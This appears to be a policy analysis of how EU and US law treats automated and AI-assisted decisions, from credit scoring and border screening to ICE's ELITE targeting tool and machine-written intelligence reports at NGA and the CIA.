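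In February 2025, the Court ruled on the trade-secret defence in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that supplying a complex formula would not be enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the material to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

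### Binns and Veale on decisions in several stages

Before either ruling, Binns and Veale (2021) examined in *Is That Your Final Decision?* how Article 22 applies when software and people handle different stages of a process. They identified five complications, which the invented cases below illustrate.

- **Selective automation.** A bank's staff read 800 of 1,000 loan applications with care, and software rejects the other 200. The bank can show that people are heavily involved overall, but 200 applicants had no human review at all.
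- **Locating the decision.** The decision might be the score, the threshold that turns the score into a refusal, or the letter that a bank employee signs.
- **Possible or actual effects.** Every air passenger goes through software that could single them out, but more than 99% notice nothing. It is unclear whether the law should treat all of them as significantly affected, or only those whom officers stop.
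- **Outcomes closed off early.** Software picks ten of 500 job applicants, and a manager interviews the ten thoroughly. Nothing the manager does can help the other 490.
- **Attention to the last step.** An inspector who examines only the interviews would find a good process and overlook the software that determined most of the outcomes.

Binns and Veale doubt that courts and regulators can work out clear, fair and consistent rules for many realistic systems of this kind. The difficulty isn't confined to Europe, since many other jurisdictions have similar prohibitions, according to a Jotwell review of their article.

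The SCHUFA ruling settles part of the second problem, because an early score can count as the decision if it largely determines what follows. The job shortlist seems to qualify even more clearly than the credit score, since every applicant the software leaves out is rejected. The ruling is much less helpful on selective automation, or on people whom a system could have affected but didn't.

A common objection is that the test is vague and covers ordinary triage. "Draws strongly" has no numerical threshold, and almost every large organisation ranks its work. For example, a tax office ranks returns for audit, and a hospital ranks referrals by urgency. If heavy reliance on a ranking were enough to meet the test, each would need a specific legal basis for sorting that clerks once did by hand.

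The requirement of a significant effect resolves much of this. If staff read every file and the software only sets the order, most people's waiting times will change only a little. That reasoning fails for urgent medical referrals, where waiting may itself do harm, and when staff never reach the bottom of the pile. In those situations the triage does decide something important, and it seems right that the law should cover it.

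Banks refused almost everyone with a low score, while passenger units discard more than four hits in five, so a hit alone is hardly "determining". The objection is stronger for cases between these two, because the ruling gives little guidance on a tool that officials follow 60% of the time. The American test of whether an output is a "principal basis" for a decision must cover the same range of cases.

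### Police, intelligence services and the AI Act

Article 22 has so far kept its wording. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing it as part of the Digital Omnibus package. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, wrote in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to remove the proposed changes to the article's structure. Il Sole 24 Ore reported in mid-2026 that the member states' ambassadors had taken the proposal off their agenda and left it to the incoming Irish presidency.

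The GDPR doesn't cover police work against crime. Article 11 of the EU's law enforcement directive applies instead, and prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides appropriate safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Consent doesn't lift the ban, presumably because few people can freely refuse the police. The article also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin, religion or health. Since Article 11 and the GDPR's Article 22 both use the words "based solely on automated processing", the SCHUFA reasoning would probably extend to a police risk score that officers nearly always follow.

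The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the tools as well as the decisions. It lists high-risk uses, among them credit assessment, law enforcement and border control, and attaches duties to them. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must also meet one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
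- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human assessment;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A supplier that calls its product a prioritisation aid would most naturally rely on the last condition. The law firm Freshfields explains that suppliers themselves declare a system exempt. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is meant to make classification more uniform. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the guidelines interpret the conditions narrowly and deny the exemption to a component of a larger AI system if the system's combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A supplier therefore can't avoid the duties by splitting a scoring system into smaller parts.

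A system on the high-risk list is always high-risk if it profiles people, as a lawyer quoted in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* stresses. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their reliability, behaviour or movements. Software that translates or indexes case files can still be exempt from high-risk status, but software that ranks travellers or borrowers by risk can't, even if a person makes every decision afterwards.

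Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match separately, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border agencies. Experiments are needed to show whether reviewers given these abilities actually catch errors.

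These duties do not yet apply to the listed uses. An amendment called the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The National Law Review (2026) reports that the amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

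The duties also won't reach most intelligence work. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company operates them. If an intelligence service and a police force use the same matching software, the Act covers the police use but not use purely for national security. The GDPR also doesn't apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security. Reviewers in an intelligence service may work under strict national rules, but the AI Act gives them no right to a tool they can understand or overrule.

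### ETIAS

The next large European screening system is the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), for visitors who don't need a visa. They will apply online and pay €20 before travelling. Software will then check each application against databases, a watchlist and risk indicators, as Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* (2026) describes. Officials in a national unit must review any application that produces a hit and approve or refuse it, while the system authorises the rest automatically.

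ETIAS can therefore approve applications automatically, but only a person can refuse one. This is selective automation as Binns and Veale describe it, but it favours the people who get no human review. The main danger to applicants comes from the indicators, which determine who needs an official's approval. A central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, is responsible for them. They cover illegal immigration and epidemics as well as security, whereas the passenger directive is limited to terrorism and serious crime.

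Indicators can discriminate without mentioning race. In its 2020 review of passenger screening, the Commission argued that units couldn't base criteria on race or religion because their systems held no such data. The Court's 2022 ruling also prohibited neutrally worded criteria that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. According to Statewatch, a board that advises Frontex on fundamental rights has since warned that an indicator using the city of residence could single out people from Detroit, where about 80% of the population is African American, even though the software would have no data on any applicant's race.

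EU-Lisa, the agency that maintains the EU's border databases, has announced that ETIAS may use AI. Statewatch, citing an EU-Lisa report, says that AI tools alone could process a decision identifying someone as a risk, and that this would conflict with the passenger ruling. Part of that ruling may not apply to ETIAS, because it interpreted the word "pre-determined" in a different law. The ruling's argument about opacity is more general, because it rests on the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also applies to ETIAS.

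Frontex has reported a growing risk that the system's data protection impact assessment will not be ready. It blames continuing legal uncertainty, because the Commission has not issued guidance that was due in 2024. Ligue des droits humains has brought a new case, in which the CJEU must consider whether Belgium's broad definition of a security risk is compatible with the rule that authorities may collect data only for specified purposes.

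The EU had planned to start ETIAS in the last quarter of 2026. The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* reported that the official website had dropped that date. Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos* reported that the Commission then confirmed another postponement without setting a new date. The delay could also affect when the AI Act's safeguards apply. Statewatch notes that EU information systems already operating before 2 August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply with the Act, so ETIAS may lose this grace period if it starts after the 2027 date.

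## The "principal basis" test and the US homeland security inventory

US federal agencies decide for themselves whether an AI tool influences a decision enough to need extra safeguards. They apply a test from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, replaced a similar one from the Biden administration.

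The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes the results for its own tools. DHS includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers. The DHS inventory gives each tool's classification and often the reason for it, so outsiders can compare a tool's stated role with other evidence of how officers use it.

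### How the test works

A use of AI is "high-impact" when its output "serves as a principal basis for" decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect may be on people's civil rights, privacy or safety, or on their access to things like housing, credit and jobs. An agency must therefore judge both how much the decision matters and how much the output contributes to it.

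The memorandum doesn't define "principal", but OMB states explicitly that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. An agency therefore can't avoid the label just by having a person review the output.

Agencies must presume that AI uses in 15 categories are high-impact. The law enforcement category includes risk assessments of individuals, identification of suspects and tracking of people's physical location. Another category covers risk assessments, including for detention, of foreign nationals seeking access to the country. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer why the use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact. The agency must normally publish a summary of its reasons, and OMB can ask for the full document, but nobody outside the agency has to agree.

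The presumption is weaker than it sounds because it applies only to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one of the categories. A footnote adds that AI can be part of such a decision without meeting that condition. In effect, the list establishes only that decisions such as arrests and asylum are important, and agencies can still argue about how much the tool contributes to them.

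If the label applies, the agency must:

- test the tool before deployment, with real-world results in mind;
- assess its purpose, data and likely effects on privacy and civil rights, with comments from a reviewer who didn't help to develop it;
- monitor its performance and any harm after deployment;
- train and assess the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
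- offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The official who accepts the tool's risks must also sign the impact assessment, so an identifiable person answers for the tool. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this and were supposed to stop using any high-impact tool that did not meet the requirements.

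An agency can also avoid duties for high-impact AI without rebutting the presumption. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt, and a Chief AI Officer may waive a duty that would increase risk or seriously impede critical operations. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact duties.

### The January 2026 inventory

DHS published its inventory on 28 January 2026. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active uses that DHS classed as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". DHS had exempted 46 of the 97 uses that it presumed or found to be high-impact. For most of the 46, it reasoned that the tool only supported a decision and was not a principal basis for it.

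Many of these exemptions were at ICE and CBP. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counts 238 uses, 86 of them in law enforcement. DHS classed only 35 of those as high-impact.

This narrow reading predates the current administration. In December 2024, under the earlier memorandum, DHS (2024) identified 39 of its 158 active uses as affecting rights or safety. That was about 25%, about the same share as 51 out of 205. The two labels aren't identical, but both depend on the phrase "a principal basis". According to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, DHS first presumed that every AI use related to immigration affected rights, then withdrew that classification in many cases.

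The inventory lists only the tools that officials report. In February 2025, the DHS inspector general found that the department had initially left out 66 uses, including ICE's face recognition system, according to Nextgov.

### ELITE on paper

The most disputed exemption is for ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), which Palantir supplies to ICE. DHS's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, gives June 2025 as the tool's starting date. Officers need addresses to find people they want to deport, but many appear in warrants and criminal records with no standard format. ELITE uses commercial language models to extract these addresses. Officers then review the "enriched leads", decide which to act on, and share those with other offices to coordinate operations.

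DHS gives three reasons for the exemption: the output is only address data in a standard format, officers check it before acting, and enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation.

Given OMB's position on oversight, human checking alone can't justify the exemption. The other two reasons are better, because providing an address isn't an accusation and an officer who knows where someone lives still needs legal grounds for an arrest. If ELITE only copied addresses from old warrants for people ICE had already decided to find, the exemption would be fairly easy to defend.

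### ELITE in the field

Reporting since January 2026 describes a much broader tool. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed internal ICE material about a map of potential deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. The addresses come partly from the federal health department, and Fortune (2026) reports that they include data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. None of these features appears in the inventory entry.

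A leaked user guide describes ELITE as a targeting tool for "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets", according to The New Republic's *ICE Is Using a Terrifying Palantir App to Determine Where to Raid*. The score runs up to 100. Officers can filter people by criteria such as criminality and location, or draw a shape on the map to select everyone inside it.

An ICE deportation officer, known in court records as JB, described the map in sworn testimony in Oregon. 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* quotes JB comparing it to Google Maps and saying that officers prefer places where the pins are dense. JB said they wouldn't go to a house with one pin and a 10% chance that the person lived there.

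A little arithmetic shows why density matters so much. Suppose that a house has one pin with a score of 10%, and an apartment complex has 30 pins with the same score. If the scores are accurate and independent, the chance of finding the person at the house is 10%, while the chance of finding at least one of the 30 people at the complex is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

Officers could expect to find about three people there. The other 27 leads would be wrong, and ICE might visit whoever really lived at those addresses. Leads too poor to justify looking for any one person can therefore still determine which neighbourhood officers go to.

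The law may also encourage officers to work by area. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* notes that a probability score alone doesn't meet the constitutional standard for a judge's warrant to enter a home. It suggests this is partly why ELITE appears better suited to area-wide operations than to visits to particular homes.

However, according to EFF, a digital rights group, Palantir says ICE uses ELITE for "prioritized enforcement", to find likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final removal orders or serious criminal charges. That may well be true of some searches, but other officers could still use the same map to choose where to conduct a sweep.

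The Oregon case offers the best evidence about the quality of the leads. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes an opinion of 27 February 2026 by Judge Mustafa Kasubhai, who wrote that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they believed agricultural workers lived. The pins marked people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean any past contact with the immigration authorities, even by people who had since become citizens. The judge also highlighted testimony that ELITE's leads were generally not accurate.

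It is less clear from the case how ELITE contributed to any particular arrest. In Woodburn, officers went to an apartment complex on "intelligence" from ICE's Portland office. They checked licence plates at random, then followed a van because its registered owner was on a target list, without confirming who was driving. The arrest therefore depended on other databases and the officers' own choices as well as any lead from ELITE's map.

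The judge also did not rule on whether ICE may use ELITE. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* summarises his preliminary injunction, which bars ICE from making warrantless civil immigration arrests in Oregon unless the officer first has probable cause to believe that the particular person is likely to escape. The government appealed in April 2026. Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* lists the case as still active in November.

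### Which decision, and which part of the tool?

DHS's justification and JB's testimony concern different decisions. DHS may be right that an address is not a principal basis for arresting someone. But JB was talking about the earlier decision of where to send officers, and the map seems to have been a principal basis for that decision at least some of the time. The choice has a significant effect on the people who live there, because officers may follow, question or detain them. ELITE's stated role is to extract data, but it appears to function as a prioritisation aid that selects places as well as people.

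How much officers depend on ELITE is uncertain. Passenger screening units in Europe report how many hits their staff discard, but no such figure is public for ELITE's leads.

DHS might also have a technical defence. M-25-21 applies only to the functions of a system that rely on AI, not to the whole system. According to the inventory, ELITE uses language models only to extract addresses. The map and filters may be ordinary software, and it isn't publicly known how ELITE calculates the confidence score. If a fixed formula written by people produces the score, it falls outside OMB's definition of AI. DHS could then have classified the AI correctly even though the memorandum didn't cover the functions that matter most to residents, which would be more a weakness of the memorandum than a breach of it.

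A high-impact label would have required ICE to test ELITE before deployment, train officers to interpret its output, and offer an appeal where appropriate. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that ELITE comes standard on deportation officers' phones, and that new recruits could open it before they had passed background checks. DHS had also published no privacy assessment for ELITE, though a separate law requires one.

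DHS's classification of ELITE was still under debate in September 2026, when Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) examined its legality in *From Records to Raids*. They found it unclear whether anyone can challenge the classification. They also asked whether ELITE is a "matching program" under federal privacy law. If it is, ICE would need a formal agreement with the agencies that supply the data, and would have to notify people and let them verify their information before acting against them. They found no public record of such an agreement and no clear sign that anyone had received notice.

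### The July 2026 revision

DHS revised its inventory in July 2026, more than three months after OMB's deadline. It filled in most of the missing safeguard entries for high-impact uses, but also changed several classifications, as FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes.

| Use | Change | What DHS disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| CBP's Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | High-impact to exempt | No reason; it erased the completed safeguard entries |
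| Consular Consolidated Database, used in screening visa applications | High-impact to exempt | It is an advanced search function and not a principal basis for any decision |
| TSA's Answer Engine, a screening tool | Raised to high-impact | No reason, but it described the safeguards and called an appeal process "not applicable" |
| ICE's License Plate Capture and Analysis | Deployed to pilot | No reason; it erased the safeguard entries, which had all read "in-progress" |
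| ICE's Real-Time Language Translation Services | Pre-deployment to deployed | In use since June 2025; it listed the vendor, risks and safeguards |

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, complained to FedScoop that when DHS lowers a tool's risk rating, "the file gets thinner". M-25-21 doesn't require an agency to apply the safeguards to an exempt tool, so blank entries may be allowed. But CBP had already done the work and could have left the entries in place with no extra effort. Erasing them makes it harder to judge whether the downgrade was justified.

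The licence-plate tool shows that changing a tool's status can remove duties as effectively as changing its classification. DHS had listed it as operational since September 2025, then changed its status to pilot. A pilot is exempt from the minimum safeguards only if its scale and duration are limited, and the inventory gives no reason to think that this one's are.

The delay also matters because some high-impact tools still lacked required safeguards in January, including Mobile Fortify, ICE's face recognition app. Agencies were supposed to stop using such tools on 3 April if the gaps remained. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked what had happened to those tools between April and July. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

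### The Hurricane Score

The revision also listed four uses as retired, including ICE's Hurricane Score. ICE had used it since February 2019 for people it was not detaining while their immigration cases were pending. The software learned patterns from earlier cases and scored each person from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. According to Just Security, people with higher scores got more intensive case management, and potentially more surveillance.

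The Hurricane Score is a useful comparison because DHS accepted that it affected people's rights. Eric Hysen, then the department's Chief AI Officer, reviewed it and found that ICE wasn't testing its output enough for bias. After further tests, his team concluded that the score showed no demographic bias, and ICE agreed to keep testing. Just Security objects that the review didn't address other risks, such as high scores for people who were unlikely to abscond.

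Even so, a senior official looked for a defect in a tool already in use, found one and got ICE to act on it. The label is meant to produce this kind of scrutiny, though that doesn't prove it caused the review. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that ICE retired the score because it hadn't helped in the way the agency intended.

### How much is "a principal basis"?

Just Security argues that because the test says "a principal basis", a decision can have several, and an AI output can meet the test by being an important factor even if it is not the predominant one. It also argues that DHS has too often treated human review as a reason to deny that a tool affects rights. Its example is a CBP system that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles at the border. An agent checks each detection, but the system's purpose is to start a series of events that can end with officers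 detaining someone.

This reading fits the text of M-25-21 better than one under which any human check is enough. It also resembles the EU court's approach in the SCHUFA case, where a credit score counted as a decision because lenders drew strongly on it. The American procedure is much more favourable to the operator, though, because DHS describes how its own officers behave and then classifies the tool accordingly, whereas in SCHUFA a German court examined how banks behaved.

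The first argument for the exemptions is proportionality. OMB tells agencies to match safeguards to the expected risk and avoid unnecessary burdens. The White House (2025) quotes Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, who blames "unnecessary bureaucracy" for much of the government's slow adoption of AI. Search and extraction tools do work that clerks once did by hand, such as copying an address from a warrant, and no one required a civil rights assessment each time. If every tool that contributed to an arrest were high-impact, the label would cover document search and the translation of routine paperwork, and officials would have less time to review tools that score people.

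Some evidence supports that last worry. DHS missed the deadline when it had about 50 high-impact uses to assess, and adding the 46 exempt ones would nearly double that number. Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the principal basis test sets "a pretty high definitional bar", which suggests that some exemptions result from OMB's wording, not only from DHS's reluctance.

Just Security goes further than a broader reading of the test and argues that AI in immigration enforcement always affects rights, because the risk comes from the whole operation and not only from the tool's output. This approach would end arguments about what counts as a principal basis, but it would also cover tools that make little difference to anyone, such as the coding assistant in ICE's inventory that helps staff find errors in software.

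A more useful test is whether a different output would have changed what officers did. A bad suggestion from the coding assistant would rarely change what happened to a particular person. A wrong address extracted from a warrant could send officers to the wrong home, so accuracy testing is worthwhile even if a full impact assessment is not. If ELITE's map had shown the densest cluster of pins in another town, officers might have gone there instead, in which case the tool did much more than retrieve information.

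The same test raises doubts about tools that DHS never presumed to be high-impact. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes another Palantir product, which summarises tips from the public and helps staff act sooner on those in urgent categories. DHS classes it as "not high-impact", which seems right only if staff eventually read every tip carefully instead of relying on the summaries.

Records of what officers opened, discarded and acted on would settle much of the argument about both tools. Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, has sued ICE and DHS for documents about Palantir's products, including contracts, training materials and correspondence. These documents could show what ICE asked Palantir to build and how ICE told officers to use it, but probably not how often officers went to the locations the map indicated.

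## Intelligence reports written by machines

OMB's requirements for high-impact AI don't apply to the intelligence agencies, some of which now use AI to produce whole reports. An immigration officer who gets a wrong address from ELITE will often discover the mistake when they go there, but a general or cabinet secretary can seldom check an intelligence report that way. They rely on the judgement of the person who wrote it, so they need to know if AI wrote it instead.

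### The "machine-generated GEOINT" label

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and other images for the US government. In June 2025 its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced a standard template that labels AI-generated products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* quotes Whitworth as saying that such a product is "100 percent machine-generated". He wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions. He suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 US intelligence agencies to use such a label routinely.

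The template also has a matrix that distinguishes two kinds of machine work. One is "exploitation", which means interpreting the image, and the other is dissemination, which means sending the result to readers. Software fills in the matrix from information about each product. NGA would not release a picture of the template or its full wording, but the two categories allow four combinations:

| Who interpreted the image | Who sent out the result | What a reader can infer |
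|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | An ordinary intelligence product |
| Person | Machine | An analyst made the finding, but nobody chose to send it at that moment or to those readers |
| Machine | Person | Someone released the finding, perhaps without checking it against the image |
| Machine | Machine | The reader may be the first person to see it |

Reaching a finding and sending it to readers can go wrong separately. If software mistakes a fuel truck for a missile launcher, the finding is false no matter who sends it. The finding in an analyst's draft may still be right even if software sends it to readers too early.

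As far as NGA has described it, the label shows how the agency made the product but gives no error rate. A reader who asks an analyst to examine the image is using the report as a flag, while one who marks an enemy position on the map without further checks has turned it into an automated determination. The label makes readers more likely to ask an analyst, but it leaves the choice to them, and they usually have less time and less training in imagery than NGA's own analysts.

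Whitworth still saw a need for human checks in some work. In situations "like targeting, like warning, like the safety of navigation", Whitworth said, a model might have to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check". At an earlier meeting, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, Whitworth had used the same three items to sum up NGA's whole mission. Taken literally, the remark would therefore require a person to check most of what NGA does. But Whitworth said only that a check "may" be needed, and could have meant only the riskiest step in each kind of work, such as the final identification of a target.

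At the same meeting, Whitworth explained why identifying targets is hard. In an airport camera's image, the face of a cooperative traveller fills about 80% of the picture. NGA's analysts look for objects that take up roughly 0.00002% of it, and often someone is trying to hide them. The analysts must also help a commander tell combatants from non-combatants, and say how confident they are in their judgment.

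### More detections than analysts can check

NGA's software makes "millions" of detections a day, according to *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025). Suppose the number is two million and an analyst needs one minute to check each. Checking them all would take about 33,300 hours a day, the full working day of some 4,200 people, or about a quarter of NGA's roughly 16,000 staff. The agency therefore can't have people check everything, and has to decide which detections they should check.

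An agency can test the model instead of checking each result. By May 2025, NGA had accredited two image-analysis models under a pilot programme that examines their reliability, security and compliance with legal and ethical standards. Accreditation can establish that a model usually works, but not that a particular result, such as the identification of a launcher in an image, is correct.

The pressure has grown since then. Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, who became NGA director in November 2025, told Congress that the data the agency takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032 (*Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, 2026). In May 2026, she promised a new framework for becoming an "AI first organization" and said people would stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most" (Breaking Defense, *AI 'blueprint' coming soon to NGA to help 'operationalize' GEOINT*, 2026).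 This commitment is looser than Whitworth's because it doesn't specify which kinds of work it covers or who decides what matters most.

NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes the agency's everyday AI as providing tip-offs and alerts that help analysts sift data, which would make the tools prioritisation aids. MeriTalk quotes the agency's operations chief, Rear Admiral Michael Baker, describing it similarly in June 2026. He said computer vision helps an analyst know which images to look at, and the analyst then works out what they mean. The label exists because some products skip the analyst's interpretation. NGA doesn't appear to have published how many do, or how often their readers ask for a human check.

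The label may be harder to apply to analysis bought from private companies. ExecutiveGov's *NGA Expands Access to Commercial Vendors for Satellite Data, AI Analytics* reports that NGA set new AI standards after introducing the disclosures. It also describes Luno, a $500 million programme that buys finished analysis, such as reports of changes at a site, instead of raw images. To label this analysis correctly, NGA would need to know how much of the contractor's work a machine did.

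### The CIA's first AI-generated report

On 9 April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* dates this to 2025, when the agency had more than 300 AI projects, but does not report that the AI worked alone. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that it did, but also says, more cautiously, that the report "may be" the first with no human involvement.

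The word "generate" could cover either version. Someone presumably at least chose the subject and gave the software access to the sources. An analyst might then have rewritten half the text, or an official might have released it without reading it. The two accounts don't identify the report's subject or readers, so outsiders can't tell whether the CIA automated an intelligence judgement or only the drafting.

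Ellis's plans for AI "coworkers" are clearer. The CIA would build them into its analysis software, within two years according to Semafor. They would draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the profession's standards and flag trends for analysts. Ellis said this "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but key judgments are an assessment's main conclusions, and a busy official may read only those. Software that drafts them is making a recommendation, even if the analyst can reject every word.

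Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has defended moving quickly, saying "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" in remarks quoted in ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). A slow agency can do harm by missing a warning, but how much risk is acceptable depends partly on whether readers can tell which reports carry it.

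### What the standards require of a report

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence revised in 2015, requires American analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. These standards concern the finished product, so they can apply to a report whether a person or a machine wrote it.

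Suppose image software counts 12 missile launchers at a base on Monday and 9 on Thursday. A language model then writes, "Three launchers have left the base, probably for an exercise."

To meet the standard on sources, the report should give the quality of both images and how accurate the software has been on similar ones. A machine can report these details more consistently than a tired analyst. If the language model also cites written reports, someone has to check that those reports exist and support the claim, because these models sometimes invent references.

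The evidence is harder to separate from the judgement. "Probably for an exercise" is plainly a judgement, and in the directive's vocabulary "probably" means a chance of 55% to 80%. "Three launchers have left" is an inference from the difference between two machine counts, though it reads like an observation. The launchers might be in a shed or under netting, or the software might have missed them on Thursday. An analyst would normally investigate these possibilities before asking why the launchers left.

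A language model can list ten alternatives in seconds, but the standard also requires the analyst to work out which alternatives fit the evidence and what new information would change the assessment. Ellis's coworkers could easily notice that a draft has no section on alternatives, but they may be much worse at noticing that a section contains only weak ones, especially if the same model wrote it.

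### Confidence without an analyst

Directive 203 distinguishes likelihood from confidence and tells analysts not to combine them in one sentence. Likelihood is how probable the event is, while confidence depends on how good a basis the analyst has for the judgement. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads can say with high confidence that the next toss has an even chance of landing heads. Someone who has never seen the coin might give the same odds, but with low confidence.

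An image model may give a possible launcher a score of 0.94. That score can be read as a likelihood only if tests show that about 94% of detections with that score are correct, a property called calibration. Even then, the figure may not hold at a base where launchers are rarer than in the tests, because a larger share of the detections there will be false.

Statements of confidence are harder to interpret when a language model writes them. A model can write "we assess with high confidence" because that phrase is common in intelligence reports. The phrase may match how often the model is right, but someone has to test that. The "we" may also not refer to anyone. When an analyst claims high confidence, a sceptical reader can call and ask what the claim rests on, and the analyst can defend it or back down. A model can also produce an explanation when asked, but it may be a plausible one composed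 afterwards rather than the real cause of the conclusion.

Defenders of machine reports could reply that human confidence is also poorly defined. Many people contribute to a major assessment, and "high confidence" may be a compromise that no single author would have chosen. Agencies also seldom have enough confirmed outcomes to test an analyst's record, while engineers can test an image model on thousands of known launchers. This is a strong reply for object recognition, where it would be better for a machine-made report to include the test results than to use the word "confidence". It could state, for example, that on similar images the software found nine in ten launchers and that one in five detections was false.

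The reply is much weaker for judgements about intentions, because nobody has thousands of confirmed cases of why a particular government moved its launchers. A confidence level for such a judgement makes sense only if a named analyst has examined the evidence and adopted the conclusion, and that review takes much of the time automation was supposed to save.

### Influence before the judgement

Software can do much to form a judgement that an analyst sincerely holds. Suppose an analyst asks a language model to summarise 400 messages about the missile base and suggest why the launchers moved. It suggests an exercise, repairs or a transfer to another base. The analyst weighs the suggestions carefully and chooses the exercise. If the government is in fact selling the launchers abroad, and the summary left out the two messages that pointed to a sale, the analyst will not find the right answer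 by weighing those three suggestions, however carefully. The analyst is in the same position as Binns and Veale's manager, who interviews ten applicants thoroughly after software has rejected 490.

A well-written, well-organised explanation can seem better supported than it is. If five analysts consult the same model and all conclude that a military exercise is likely, their agreement may be closer to one opinion than to five. New analysts may also get less practice at framing questions themselves, a skill they have traditionally learned by arguing over drafts with senior colleagues.

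It is uncertain how strong these effects are in real intelligence work. Some precautions take little effort. Agencies can ask analysts to write down their own explanations before they open the model's, and can keep the prompts and outputs with the finished report so that an investigator could trace a mistaken judgement back to a bad summary. NGA's label doesn't seem designed to record this kind of influence. Its two known categories cover only interpreting images and sending out results, so a report marked as human work could have taken its central idea from a machine.

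### The 2024 rules

The Biden administration's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (Executive Office of the President, October 2024) set rules for AI in national security systems. It banned agencies from circulating analysis "based solely on AI outputs" unless it carried warnings that made this clear to readers. NGA's label is the sort of warning the framework called for.

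The framework required more than a warning for high-impact AI, which it defined using the same "principal basis" test as OMB. It presumed that AI was high-impact when it was the sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence analysis. An agency using high-impact AI had to test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators, guard against automation bias and establish which people were accountable. It also had to report the use each year to the president's national security adviser. A Chief AI Officer could waive individual duties for up to a year at a time.

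Both rules on reports applied only when AI worked alone. An analyst could arguably take a report outside them by correcting two sentences, although the general definition of high-impact AI might still have covered it. The uncertainty about the CIA's first report therefore affects which rules applied to it. If the report was finished analysis and Semafor is right that no person was involved, the framework required a warning to readers and presumed a high impact. If a person did substantial work on it, those two rules probably didn't apply.

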